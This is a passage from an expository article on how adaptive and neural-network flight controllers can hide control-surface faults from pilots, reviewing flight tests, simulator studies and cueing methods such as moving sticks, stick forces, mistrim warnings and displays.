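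Here the gain is a separate signal that a display could show. A pilot who saw that it had doubled could infer that the elevator had lost half its effectiveness, provided the pilot had moved the stick enough for the controller to learn and the elevator was the problem.

Takase, Entzinger and Suzuki designed such a system for pilots flying by hand, and hiding the fault was part of their aim. They write in *Interaction between a Fault-tolerant Flight Control System using Simple Adaptive Control* that "pilots will feel as if they are controlling the ordinary (undamaged) aircraft".

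They tested the adaptive controller in a simulator with a retired airline pilot, who followed a target pitch angle on his instruments. After 80 seconds, the elevator lost 90% of its effectiveness. Without the adaptive controller, the aircraft became sluggish, and the pilot made larger inputs and felt that the trim had changed. With it, his inputs hardly changed when the fault began. He felt a slight change but did not mind it.

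So the controller did not hide the fault completely, but a pilot who doesn't mind a change is unlikely to look for its cause. One pilot's informal comment is weak evidence. The record of his stick movements is stronger, because it shows that the controller had taken over the extra work his hand would otherwise have done.

An elevator reduced to a tenth of its normal effectiveness has to move ten times as far for the same result. If its travel is 20 degrees, a manoeuvre that used to take 2 degrees now takes all 20. Small stick inputs still work normally, but moving the stick beyond the first tenth of its travel produces no stronger response from the aircraft.

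### A learned correction on top of the command

A controller can add a learned correction to a conventional command instead of changing its existing gains. NASA tried this in 2006 on the NF-15B, a modified fighter with no mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe the flights in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*.

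The conventional part of the controller used a simplified aerodynamic model to calculate which surface movements would produce the response the pilot wanted. Ordinary feedback, including integral action, acted on the remaining error. Three neural networks then added corrections to the roll, pitch and yaw commands, adjusting their weights until the error shrank. The system needed no information about what had failed, or even where the surfaces were.

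The correction in each axis is a separate signal, so a display could show how much extra roll or pitch the network was commanding. It could not show which surface had failed, and it would understate the fault because the integral action in the conventional part of the controller corrects some of it. If a fault needs 2 units of correction and the integrator supplies 1.5, the network's output is only the remaining 0.5, a quarter of the total.

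On some flights the team locked the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces, away from its normal position. The largest offset was 4 degrees, and these are the positions that the surfaces took up, in degrees:

| Surface | No failure | Left stabilator offset by 4 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Left stabilator | 3.3 | −0.7 |
| Right stabilator | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Left aileron | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| Right aileron | 0.5 | −5.2 |

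The rudders and the canards (small surfaces ahead of the wings) hardly moved. The right stabilator had taken over the pitch trim, and the ailerons were opposing the roll. On an aeroplane like this, the stick can stay centred even when anyone who could see those angles would know at once that something was badly wrong.

The unusual positions also put unusual loads on the structure, so the team chose manoeuvres with predicted loads of no more than 70% of the design limit. Aileron loads still occasionally reached 84%. The team had hoped to calculate the loads on board as a safety check, but the model needed too much memory, so engineers on the ground monitored them instead. An adaptive controller can thus restore an aircraft's normal response without restoring its normal strength, and the pilot can't feel the difference through the stick.

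One of the safety features, a limiter, would also let a slow fault through. It disconnected the research system if the networks' commands changed too quickly for too long or went beyond fixed outer limits. Between those limits, its allowed range moved with the command. The networks needed this freedom to retrim a lopsided aeroplane, but such a limiter gives no sign of a slowly growing correction until the correction reaches the outer limit. The team also ruled out stabilator offsets larger than 4 degrees because of the jolt a disconnection would cause.

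Two pilots rated the aeroplane on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Ratings up to 3 are Level 1, or satisfactory without improvement, and ratings from 4 to 6 are Level 2. The results were mixed. One failure made the canards react wrongly to the angle of attack, which reduced the aeroplane's stability. With the networks on, Pilot A rated formation flying the same as in the healthy aeroplane and called the response "very predictable". Pilot B thought the aeroplane was less precise than the healthy one.

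When Pilot B tracked another aircraft in a hard turn with the left stabilator locked 2 degrees off, his pitch ratings worsened from 2 and 2.5 without the networks to 5 and 6 with them. Bomben and colleagues concluded that the networks made the aeroplane much more prone to pitch oscillations with this type of failure. A pilot would notice the oscillations but might well blame the controller rather than the locked stabilator.

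The NF-15B team also measured success against an envelope of "maximum unnoticeable added dynamics", the range within which a pilot cannot distinguish the aircraft's response from the model's. With the canard failure and no networks, the response fell outside the envelope, and the networks brought it closer to the model. If adaptation brings a failed aircraft inside the envelope, the pilot should be unable to feel the failure in its response. Lu, Pool and van Paassen used the same kind of envelope to choose how far to vary the pitch response of a simulated Cessna Citation, which 15 people then flew in a tracking task.

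### When the estimate is wrong

In 2009 NASA asked researchers for ideas for further flight experiments on adaptive control. The replies and a workshop in Chicago produced three topics, one of which was how aware pilots should be of an adaptive system and how they should interact with it. The flights that followed, in a modified F/A-18, dealt mainly with another topic, whether simple adaptive controllers could work well enough to be easier to certify. Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues note in *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity* that the US authorities had not then certified any adaptive controller for commercial aircraft.

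The fault estimate in these controllers was explicit. In each axis, the adaptive part of the command had the form

θ̂·x + σ̂

where x is the measured rate of pitch or roll. The parameter θ̂ estimates how far the aircraft's damping has changed, and σ̂, which only the most complex version had, estimates a disturbance from elsewhere. The aircraft recorded both and sent them to the ground. A gauge for the pilot would have been easy to add, but the flights give several reasons to distrust it.

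In *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues simulated a 117% loss of roll damping, so the aircraft tended to speed up a roll instead of resisting it. In one run, Pilot A was using a controller of intermediate complexity to fly close behind another aircraft. The controller's adaptive parameter had settled at the right value to cancel the fault. Then the other aircraft's wake began to push on one wing, causing a steady roll error. The controller responded to this error as if it came from the damping and moved the parameter to zero, which brought the fault back. About two seconds later the parameter had the right size but the wrong sign, which doubled the effect of the fault, and the aircraft went into a severe roll oscillation.

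A gauge driven by that parameter would have indicated a healthy aircraft just as the fault returned. A warning based on the most complex controller's σ̂ would have made the opposite error, a false alarm. In a healthy aircraft, σ̂ swung back and forth with the pilot's own aggressive inputs, with no sign of turbulence or wake.

The estimate can also indicate the wrong cause of a fault. Schaefer and colleagues simulated a fault in which moving the stick sideways also commanded pitch. The two simpler controllers had no term for this, so they changed their estimate of pitch damping, even though the actual damping was normal. This reduced the unwanted pitching a little. In the most complex controller, the disturbance estimate σ̂ followed the true disturbance fairly well.

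The parameters measure which correction reduces the error. An engineer can use this when studying the recordings afterwards, but it does not give a pilot a diagnosis to act on.

In the same flights, the most complex controller made much of the correction that the pilot would otherwise have made by hand. While Pilot A flew behind the other aircraft's left wing, that aircraft's wake forced him to hold the stick slightly to one side. Because of the fault, this roll input also pitched his aircraft, so he had to hold a pitch input to cancel the motion. The most complex controller nearly halved the pitch input he needed for a given roll input, and the other two pilots' recordings showed the same trend. All three pilots rated precise tracking the same as in the healthy aircraft.

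An adaptive controller does not always take away a cue that the pilot would have used. Pilot B felt the coupling between roll and pitch, but the other two pilots often reported noticing none, even though all three had switched on the fault themselves. Those two may have been correcting for the coupling without thinking, like the Delft pilots who kept trimming away the effect of ice.

Pilot D flew with the left stabilator locked and the most complex controller engaged, and said that the aircraft felt like a "normal Hornet" except for its sensitivity in pitch. He gave the same ratings when no adaptive controller was on, so his comment doesn't show that the controller masked the fault.

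The F/A-18's pilots could turn adaptation on or off, and Hanson and colleagues describe it as representative of an emergency system that the pilot starts. Such a system can't hide the onset of a fault, because the pilot has to notice trouble before turning it on. It might still hide a fault that gets worse afterwards.

### The X-15 accident

Aircraft had adaptive controllers long before they had neural networks. The third X-15 rocket aeroplane, the subject of *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, had a self-adaptive controller called the MH-96. The MH-96 kept its gains as high as possible and reduced them when the control surfaces began to oscillate.

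On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance interfered with the aeroplane's controls during the climb. Near the top of its flight, the aeroplane drifted far off its heading, and the pilot, Michael Adams, may have misread an indicator and steered the wrong way. The aeroplane went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It recovered, but the controller then drove it into a rapid pitch oscillation and did not reduce its gain enough to stop the oscillation. The aeroplane broke up, and Adams died.

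This is a weak example of a masked fault, because the trouble began with a disturbance, a drifting heading and probably a misunderstood display, not with damage that the controller hid from the pilot. It is a better example of the problem in the F/A-18 flights, where an adaptive parameter had the wrong value at a bad moment. A pilot can feel the resulting oscillation but cannot directly feel a gain.

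### A trained policy in place of the inner loop

A trained policy can replace the entire inner control loop. The policy is a neural network that receives the measured state and the target many times a second and outputs commands for the control surfaces. Engineers train it in simulation by scoring how well the aircraft follows its target and adjusting the network's weights to raise the score.

*Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (Dally and van Kampen, 2022) describes a controller trained to fly a simulated jet. In soft actor-critic training, one network issues the commands while others estimate how well those commands will work. The trained controller could complete a climbing turn with the rudder jammed 15 degrees off centre, or with ailerons that had lost 70% of their effectiveness.

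A policy can compensate for a fault without estimating it. A policy without memory reacts only to the current readings. It corrects the aircraft's deviations whatever their cause, and none of its internal values needs to represent a jammed rudder.

If the policy has a memory, its internal values can contain some information about the fault, based on how the aircraft has responded over the last few seconds. But this information is spread over many values that have no units or labels. Engineers can use simulated faults to train a second network that converts those values into a fault description. They have no good reason to trust that description for a kind of fault that the simulation left out.

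Designers can also give the policy a description of the fault as an input, for example that the left aileron has 30% of its normal effectiveness. A separate detection system has to supply that description in flight, so the cockpit could display it too. If the detector misses a fault, a robust policy may still correct for it, and then neither the display nor the aircraft's behaviour will show the pilot that anything is wrong.

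The controller can also estimate its own uncertainty. One common method is to train several networks for the same job and compare their outputs. If five networks all output elevator commands between 2.9 and 3.1 degrees, the situation is probably much like those in their training. If the commands range from 1 to 6 degrees, the situation is probably unfamiliar, and the system could warn the pilot.

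That would help with unfamiliar faults. But the more faults the engineers include in training, the more closely the networks will agree when one of those faults occurs. Five networks all trained on a half-strength aileron may show no uncertainty when an aileron loses half its strength. Low uncertainty means that the controller was trained on something similar, and the aeroplane may still be badly damaged.

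Even with an opaque policy, the commands to the actuators remain available. If the ailerons sit 5 degrees from their usual position in level flight, a comparison with normal flights will show it without anyone having to interpret the network. This comparison works well for a constant offset but less well for a loss of effectiveness.

### How quickly should a controller adapt?

While a controller is still adapting, the pilot has to deal with part of the fault. *Adaptive Controller Effects on Pilot Behavior* reports an experiment with control-surface failures in which pitch errors, roll errors and stick input were larger during adaptation and increased with the time the controller took to adapt. It recommends adapting as fast as possible, which keeps the aircraft closer to its path and gives the pilot and the controller less time to work against each other.

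Trujillo and Gregory (2013), in *Adaptive Controller Adaptation Time and Available Control Authority Effects on Piloting*, found that a controller that adapted in three seconds helped pilots most. It improved their lateral and longitudinal tracking, and they rated the aircraft as more controllable. Their workload also fell with the adaptive controller.

But the extra stick input is the cue that lets a pilot notice a fault. In the Illinois tracking task, the early burst of detections by people who were steering lasted little more than a second. If the same holds for pilots, adaptation that takes three seconds would still leave time for these early detections, but adaptation that takes half a second might not. A pilot who is talking to air traffic control or reading a checklist during those seconds would miss the cue, which does not come back.

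Trujillo and Gregory also tested displays meant to replace the lost information by showing what percentage of the available safe flight envelope a manoeuvre was using. With the displays, altitude errors and mental demand went up, and controllability ratings fell slightly. Trujillo and Gregory suggest that better awareness of the aircraft's condition may outweigh these drawbacks. That may be true, but they measured the drawbacks and not the benefit, and pilots would face the drawbacks on every flight while benefiting only on the rare flight when something has failed.

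### The case for hiding the fault

A pilot who can feel that the aircraft has changed may be too busy controlling it to do much else. In an earlier experiment without an adaptive controller, described in *Piloting Changes to Changing Aircraft Dynamics*, Trujillo and Gregory had four pilots follow a moving pitch target in 35 half-minute runs each, with various settings for how the aircraft responded. Their average error was 1.64 degrees with the fastest natural response and 2.46 degrees with the slowest. A delay of 150 milliseconds also increased the error, and several pilots said the worst combinations could lead to oscillations.

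Takase and colleagues also simulated a landing in which the elevator lost 75% of its effectiveness about 20 seconds before the flare. Without the adaptive controller, the pilot could not raise the nose properly, and the aircraft touched down almost flat, at 0.1 degrees, which risks damaging the nose gear. With the controller, the flare was close to normal. The pilot had little time to identify the fault and learn a new way of landing, so hiding the fault was probably better in this case.

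Bomben and colleagues write that when severely damaged aircraft have landed safely, the pilots have usually been both very skilled and very lucky, and that adaptive control could reduce the need for such skill and luck. An adaptive controller can correct a fault that the pilot would have noticed but could not have controlled.

It is less clear how much adaptive layers reduce a pilot's ability to notice faults. The NF-15B crews selected each failure themselves, in a procedure that could take 14 switch and button presses, and the F/A-18 pilots triggered theirs with a button on command, so neither programme could measure whether a pilot would notice an unexpected fault. Orr describes flights in which two NASA pilots steered 25 trajectories with and without an adaptive controller meant for the Space Launch System rocket, but the concern there was adverse interaction between pilot and controller.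 The remark by Takase and colleagues' retired pilot comes closest to evidence about noticing. The claim that adaptive layers remove cues is therefore mainly an inference from their design, supported by recordings of pilots making smaller corrections. The inference is fairly safe for the feel of the stick, but a pilot may still notice a fault from a noise, a vibration or the look of the wing.

The strongest benefit claimed for masking a fault is that it gives the pilot time, but the pilot can use that time only if they know about the fault. With the left stabilator locked 4 degrees off, the NF-15B's ailerons were already about 6 degrees from neutral in steady flight. A pilot who knew that could avoid a strong crosswind, fly gently and land soon, but one who felt only a normal aeroplane would probably continue the flight as planned.

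## Can the missing cues be given back?

Designers can tell a pilot about a compensated fault by making the controls move, letting the pilot feel the controller's command, adding an artificial force to the stick or putting a message on a display. Each method carries a different signal, and some signals stay at zero as long as the compensation is working.

### Controls that move with the automation

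Pilots generally value moving controls. In *A comparative survey of the utility of cross-cockpit linkages*, Field and Harris (1998) surveyed 157 commercial pilots who flew either fly-by-wire or conventional aircraft. In many fly-by-wire designs, the two pilots' controls were no longer linked and the autopilot no longer moved them. The pilots' answers suggested that these changes may have weakened communication between the pilots, and between the pilots and the aircraft. Pilots of conventional aircraft found the column's position useful for anticipating pitch and roll. These are the opinions of pilots used to different cockpits, so they don't show that pilots without the cues miss more faults.

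There is less evidence on thrust levers. Some autothrottles move the levers as they change the thrust, while others leave them in a fixed position. Moving levers can reveal uneven thrust while the speed is still normal, but the Sriwijaya crew had that cue and did not use it. A fair test would compare pilots' responses to the same engine fault with moving and with fixed levers. Without such a test, the case for moving levers rests mainly on pilots' opinions and on the analogy with columns.

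Researchers have run more experiments on side-sticks. A passive side-stick contains only springs and dampers. *A review of active inceptor systems technology* (Qi, Whidborne and Lu, 2026) defines an active one as having electric actuators that can produce programmed forces. ("Inceptor" is the engineers' word for a pilot's control.) A computer can couple two active sticks so that each pilot feels what the other is doing. Experiments on coupled sticks have mostly tested whether a monitoring pilot catches a colleague's mistakes. This is a fair substitute for testing whether a pilot catches an autopilot's mistakes, except that a bad landing develops in seconds and a masked fault may take an hour.

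In *Influence of Coupled Sidesticks on the Pilot Monitoring's Awareness During Flare*, Uehara and Niedermeier had 12 pilots monitor landings in a simulator resembling an Airbus A320. Recorded inputs replaced the pilot flying in five landings: one normal, two hard with too little pull on the stick, and two with too much pull. Each participant monitored all five twice, once with a stick that moved with the recorded inputs and once with a stick that stayed still. They held the stick loosely and took over below 50 feet if they thought it necessary.

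All 12 pilots said the coupling helped them perceive the other pilot's inputs, and nine found it useful for deciding whether to take over. But they took over no sooner with it. In the bad landings that could be compared, they took over earlier with the moving stick 21 times and later 19 times. Uehara and Niedermeier think the pilots were following standard procedures, which require them to act on instrument limits, such as a pitch angle of 7.5 degrees, whatever the stick is doing. One pilot said the stick made little difference in the hard landings. The cue in those landings was the absence of a pull, much like the passive autopilot failures that Vreuls and colleagues' pilots often missed.

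Wolfert (2024), in *The Effects of Haptic Feedback on a Pilot Monitoring's Performance*, found a much larger effect with 20 airline pilots in an A320 simulator:

| Mistake by the pilot flying | Prevented outcome | Coupled sticks | Passive sticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not raise the nose before touchdown | Hard landing | 90% | 10% |
| Raised the nose too far on take-off | Tail striking the runway | 70% | 20% |

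The two experiments measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Uehara and Niedermeier timed the takeover, while Wolfert counted the accidents that pilots prevented. When a pilot takes over a coupled stick, it is already where the other pilot was holding it, so the first correction may be better even if it comes no earlier. In most of Wolfert's runs, a real person was also flying and could respond to a spoken warning. However, the timings from the earlier experiment don't support Wolfert's conclusion that coupled sticks let pilots anticipate the bad landing.

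Wolfert also looked at ten years of accident and incident reports. Jets with passive side-sticks made 31% of all jet flights but had 47.5% of the recorded hard landings and 41.8% of the tail strikes. They had hard landings at about twice the rate of other jets, and tail strikes at about 1.6 times the rate. These aircraft differ from the others in many ways besides the stick, and Wolfert says the cause is uncertain.

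Coupling also has risks. According to Uehara and Niedermeier, Airbus left the A320's sticks uncoupled partly so that a single failure could not affect both. In *Electronic Coupled Active Sidesticks in Dual Pilot Helicopters for Instructional Flights*, Sampaio writes that linked controls are crucial to awareness in training, but that two pilots can lose control of the helicopter if both act on the controls during a handover close to obstacles. Sampaio proposes an electronic link that can separate the controls when necessary.

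A back-driven stick helps operators detect a silent fault only if the correction passes through the stick. The stick moves off centre when an autopilot holds an aeroplane level against an offset, but it stays centred when a compensating layer below the stick makes the same correction, because the autopilot then has nothing unusual to command.

### Letting a supervisor feel the command

How much can a monitor work out from the command alone? Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, studied this with a joystick that made a cursor follow a moving target. The position of the joystick set the cursor's speed. Suppose the operator moves the joystick in proportion to the gap between target and cursor:

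u = K·(r − y)

Here u is the command, r the position of the target, y the position of the cursor, and K how strongly the operator responds to a gap. Rearranging gives

r = u/K + y

A supervisor who can see only the cursor has to assume that the operator is on target, so the best guess for the target r is the cursor position y. A supervisor who also knows the command can estimate the target more closely. With a K of 4.3, as in the simulation by Gilbert and colleagues, a cursor at 10 and a command of 8.6 put the target at 12. The estimate isn't exact because the operator reacts with a short delay, but in the simulation its typical error was about 30% smaller than that of the cursor position alone.

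In the experiment, an experimenter acted as the operator and tracked a target that kept switching between three irregular paths. Ten participants saw all three paths on their own screen and pressed a key to show which one they thought the operator was following. Their own joystick was either disconnected, moving in front of them with their hands off it, or moving under their hand:

| Operator's command | Share of time with the right target | Delay (s) | Operator's tracking error |
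|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 86.6% | 0.61 | 1.15 |
| Seen | 84.7% | 0.56 | 1.57 |
| Felt | 88.3% | 0.49 | 1.45 |

Participants did best when they could feel the command, but the differences were small. In a 90-second trial, they answered correctly for about a second and a half longer when they felt the command than when it was hidden. The only pairwise difference in accuracy that Gilbert and colleagues report as significant was between feeling the command and seeing it, and they give no test result for the delays. The evidence that feeling the command works better than seeing it is therefore stronger than the evidence for presenting it at all. Several participants said that when they could only see the joystick move, they ignored it or found it distracting.

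The conditions also differed in other ways. The operator tracked less accurately when the joysticks were linked, partly because of the added weight, and poor tracking makes the target harder to identify, which may have hidden some of the benefit of the command. But participants practised the task with the command hidden and with it felt, never with it seen, which could have put the visual condition at a disadvantage.

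The experiment tested whether people could recognise an operator's intention. Nothing in the system was faulty, and the same equation shows how a fault could mislead them. In the worked example, the autopilot has a proportional gain of 4 and holds the wings level with a command of −2. The equation gives

r = −2/4 + 0 = −0.5

To recognise a fault from the command, an operator also needs to know the target. A supervisor who assumes that the aeroplane is healthy would conclude that the autopilot's target is half a degree of bank. If the supervisor knew that the target was 0, they could conclude instead that the autopilot was counteracting something.

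The joystick in this experiment also moved constantly, and participants could only follow it, whereas drivers in haptic shared control can push back. A hand resting on a stick that creeps two units to one side during an hour's flight has much less to feel.

### Forces that warn the pilot

A motor in the stick can also produce a force that does not represent the position of the control surfaces. *Use of Active Inceptor Cueing to Mitigate Pilot-Vehicle System Loss of Control* (Klyde, Liang and colleagues, 2012) describes two such systems. The first, Smart-Cue, recreates the resistance that pilots felt in some older hydraulic controls when an actuator reached its maximum speed. It compares the control surface's actual position with the position an ideal one would have reached, and resists the pilot when the gap is too large. It does not apply the force every time the actuator reaches its maximum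 speed, because this often happens harmlessly and pilots would learn to disregard the many false alarms.

In early flights in a modified Learjet, the force worked well at cruise, but on landing the pilot could not comfortably line up with the runway without "fighting" it. The team added a second function that makes the aircraft respond less to the stick as the gap grows, so that the force can be smaller. Five test pilots then evaluated the combination. On one landing with a slow actuator and no assistance, the aircraft rolled back and forth so badly that the safety pilot took over. With both functions on, the aircraft did not oscillate this way on the same kind of landing.

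The second system, the Smart Adaptive Flight Effective Cue or SAFE-Cue, applies the idea to aircraft with adaptive controllers. It works roughly as follows:

1. A computer model predicts how fast the nose of the healthy aircraft would rise or fall in response to the pilot's input.
2. The system compares this prediction with the measured pitch rate.
3. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the stick becomes stiffer and harder to move.
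4. If the difference exceeds another threshold, the system also weakens the pilot's command, at most to a quarter of its normal strength.

Klyde and colleagues considered comparing elevator positions instead. But an adaptive controller has to move the elevator unusually far to make up for a damaged one, so the cue would have opposed this correction. Comparing pitch rates avoids this problem, but if the controller fully restores the normal pitch rate, there is no difference and the pilot feels nothing. SAFE-Cue therefore signals that adaptation is falling short, although Klyde and colleagues say it alerts the pilot that the adaptive system is active.

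In the earlier example, an elevator loses half its effectiveness while the controller adapts. If the pilot asks for 5 degrees a second, the aircraft at first delivers only 2.5. With a cue set to come on when the shortfall exceeds 2 degrees a second, the pilot feels it at first. In less than half a second, the controller closes enough of the gap to switch the cue off, although the elevator is still half as effective as it should be.

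Two test pilots tried SAFE-Cue in a simulator, following a moving pitch target with a failed elevator. Their Cooper-Harper ratings, where lower is better, improved from 7 to 3 and from 6 to 4. One pilot stayed within a degree of the target 47% of the time, up from 27%, and the severe oscillations both had experienced disappeared. The stick force accounted for only part of the improvement. In one pair of runs with the same failure, the rating was 5 with the force alone and 3 when the command was also weakened. These ratings measure how well the pilots could control the aircraft, not whether they knew what had failed.

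Systems Technology, Inc., which developed SAFE-Cue, later had three test pilots each make two flights with it in a Learjet. The company's own web page, *Flight Test Evaluations of SAFE-Cue*, calls the evaluation successful.

Other researchers use the force to show how close the aircraft is to its limits. Many fly-by-wire airliners already stop or discourage the pilot from banking too steeply or flying too slowly, but these limits, like the setting of the Comair stick shaker, are based on a clean, undamaged aircraft. In *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm*, Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2017) tested a system that recalculates the limits during flight, displays them, makes the side-stick stiffer near them and prevents the pilot from exceeding them.

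Seven airline pilots flew an approach at Amsterdam while ice slowly built up on the wings. The ice reduced the steepest safe bank by more than 10 degrees, and the conventional system did not show this. With the new system, the pilots stayed significantly further from the limits on speed, bank and angle of attack. In a second scenario, a sudden downdraught near Nice, the new system made no measurable difference because the pilots followed the escape procedure they had learned in training.

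Lombaerts and colleagues switched on the display, the stick forces and the protections together, so the pilots' gains can't be credited to touch. One pilot flew faster in the ice because the display showed the reduced limits. Pilots ranked the speed limit shown on the display first among the new cues, and the same limit felt through the stick second.

The cue also depends on a good estimate of the limits. In Lombaerts and colleagues' calculations for one flight condition, a 10% change in the wing's maximum lift moves the safe bank limit from 53 to 49 degrees. If the system's estimate doesn't account for that change, the stick will still feel normal at 50 degrees.

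The kind of force matters too. Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluating Stick Stiffness and Position Guidance for Feedback on Flight Envelope Protection* that their earlier design, which warned pilots with vibrations, had not improved their performance. They turned to changing the stick's stiffness and guiding its position. In *Active inceptor tactile cue design and evaluation using a flight simulator environment*, a neural network estimates how much further the pilot can safely move the elevator control, and an active side-stick turns the estimate into a force. A learned layer can therefore give the pilot a cue as well as take one away, but the pilot then has to trust the network's estimate.

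### Mistrim warnings and autopilot disconnection

A displayed message can identify a problem more explicitly than a force on the controls. Integrated Publishing's *Operator and Crewmember Checklist for C-26E Aircraft*, for a twin-engined military transport, describes a red E (for elevator) or A (for ailerons) that appears on the main flight displays when the autopilot is flying out of trim. If the letter stays on for more than a few seconds, the pilot has to hold the controls firmly, disengage the autopilot, retrim and check that the fuel is balanced. The checklist warns of a force "in excess of 25 pounds" (about 110 newtons) when the autopilot disconnects. The pilot must not re-engage it until the cause has been found and corrected.

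Unlike control feel alone, this warning identifies the axis, which made the difference for Vreuls and colleagues' pilots, and it comes while the autopilot is still holding the load. The pilot can therefore prepare for the force and choose when to take it up. But if the warning depends on the load on the autopilot's servo, it will go out once automatic trim has taken over that load.

US certification rules also require a warning when an autopilot disengages. *Redesign for sudden autopilot disconnection needed, say flight safety experts* (2013), a news release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes this as a visual and an auditory warning after the autopilot has shut off. From such a warning, the crew learns that they now have control, but not that the autopilot had been holding the wheel 20 degrees to the left.

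The release reports on two articles in which Eric Geiselman and three colleagues argue that the warning should come before the autopilot disconnects. They propose that an autopilot hand over control as one pilot does to another, with the receiving pilot confirming that they have it. This would suit an autopilot that is slowly running out of authority, but one that has suddenly lost its airspeed data may be unable to fly safely while it waits for the pilot to confirm. The warning also has to be based on something that changes early, such as the remaining margin of authority. The FAA asked for an alert of that kind in its 2001 policy, and the difficulty is where to set the threshold.

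In the worked example, the command has a limit of 3 units. If an offset grows by 0.1 units a second, a warning at half the limit comes after 15 seconds and leaves the pilot another 15 before the controller saturates. But a gust that takes 1.5 units of command to counter would also set off the warning in a healthy aeroplane. The designer could require the command to stay above the threshold for five seconds, which would filter out short gusts and leave the pilot ten seconds. A threshold at 80% of the limit would cause fewer nuisance warnings but leave only six seconds, even without the filter.

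An early warning helps more when the fault grows slowly. In the China Airlines 747, an alert when the wheel reached 20 degrees would have come 38 seconds before the autopilot hit its limit and well over a minute before the captain disconnected it. In the Comair aeroplane, an alert when the wheel reached 10 degrees would have given the crew about eight seconds.

### Displays of damage and remaining authority

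A more ambitious display would show the pilot what is broken. *Inductive Learning Approaches for Improving Pilot Awareness of Aircraft Faults* (Spirkovska, Iverson and Poll, 2005) describes one designed for an airliner with a neural-network flight controller. The paper compares such a controller to the "strong, silent type" of captain who takes charge and explains nothing.

Their system first learns what normal flight looks like. It takes 30 minutes of simulated flight without faults and groups moments that had similar pilot commands and similar extra corrections from the controller. In flight, it finds the group closest to the current situation and measures how far the corrections in pitch, roll and yaw are from normal. A second program, trained on simulated faults, matches the pattern of differences to a type of damage, such as a stuck rudder or a weakened left aileron. The system then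 speaks a warning and offers more detail on a screen.

This partly answers Norman's objection that a program written to detect one kind of growing correction would miss the next problem. The first stage reacts to any correction that is unusual for the manoeuvre, so it doesn't need a list of faults. The second stage names the fault, but its list covers only stuck and weakened control surfaces, so it may misname other kinds of fault or fail to name them. The training flights covered only cruise at 28,000 to 36,000 feet, so the system would need separate training on what is normal during an approach.

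Spirkovska and colleagues call their results preliminary. They could detect and classify faults in simulation, but they had only a rough idea of how to calculate which manoeuvres a damaged aircraft could still perform. A pilot would probably need to know those manoeuvres more than which part had broken.

*Flight Envelope Information-Augmented Display for Enhanced Pilot Situation Awareness*, by Ackerman, Seefeldt and colleagues, describes a display that marks the safe range of speed, bank and pitch on the ordinary instruments. It also shows these limits in terms of control inputs, so pilots can see how much further they can move the stick before the automation intervenes. Ackerman and colleagues had planned tests with pilots but had not yet carried them out.

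Even a good display needs space and may take up the pilot's attention. Ackerman and colleagues note that placing two of their new indicators beside the attitude display conflicts with an FAA rule on the layout of flight instruments. Trujillo and Gregory found that displays of the available flight envelope made flying more mentally demanding.

### Will the operator notice and understand?

The remedies would respond very differently to the fault in the worked example. Suppose the offset has stopped growing, the correction is −2 out of a possible 3, and the aeroplane is flying level:

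| Remedy | What the pilot gets |
|---|---|
| Back-driven stick, autopilot making the correction | A stick two units off centre |
| Back-driven stick, hidden layer making the correction | A centred stick |
| Force based on the aircraft's response, as in SAFE-Cue | Nothing, because the response is normal |
| Force near the flight limits | Nothing until the pilot manoeuvres, then an earlier force if the system has updated its limits |
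| Mistrim warning based on servo load | A warning until the trim takes over the load |
| Display of authority in use at the actuator | Two-thirds of the authority in use |

Only the last of these works wherever the correction is made, and it doesn't require a hand on the control. But a pilot who has no reason to suspect a fault may not look at it, so it would need an alert as well.

A cue on the stick can reach a pilot who is looking elsewhere, but only one who is holding the stick. In the TU Delft icing experiment, most pilots with their hands off the column missed its movement, and Uehara and Niedermeier had to tell their pilots to keep hold of the stick. A device worn on the body would avoid this problem. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people supervised ground and aerial vehicles with hazard cues that they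 saw, felt as vibrations on the body, or both. Their awareness scores were higher with the vibrations than with the visual cues alone, and adding the visual cues to the vibrations did not raise the scores further. A steady offset would be harder to convey through vibration than a hazard warning, because people soon stop noticing a constant buzz.

The vibrations did not increase workload either. Wolfert's pilots reported less workload with coupled sticks, and so did most of Uehara and Niedermeier's. One of the latter said he could feel his colleague already correcting a deviation, so he did not have to keep watching it. Another found the moving stick annoying on the first landing but got used to it within two or three. Touch cues don't seem to burden pilots much in short experiments, though even a few false alarms might do so over a long flight.

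Misreading the cues is harder to prevent. Three of the pilots in Uehara and Niedermeier's study said they would rather base a takeover on the instruments or the view outside, and two of them called the stick's movement subjective. Several pilots thought they would need training or experience to interpret it, and none of the pilots had flown with coupled side-sticks before. Simulator practice might also help pilots recognize faults, if it let them feel how an autopilot holds the wheel against a failing engine or ice buildup.

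Without that experience, an accurate cue can lead an operator to make the wrong correction, as the turned wheel may have done on the Sriwijaya flight. A message that the autopilot was holding the wheel to the right to counter a left roll would have made that mistake less likely.
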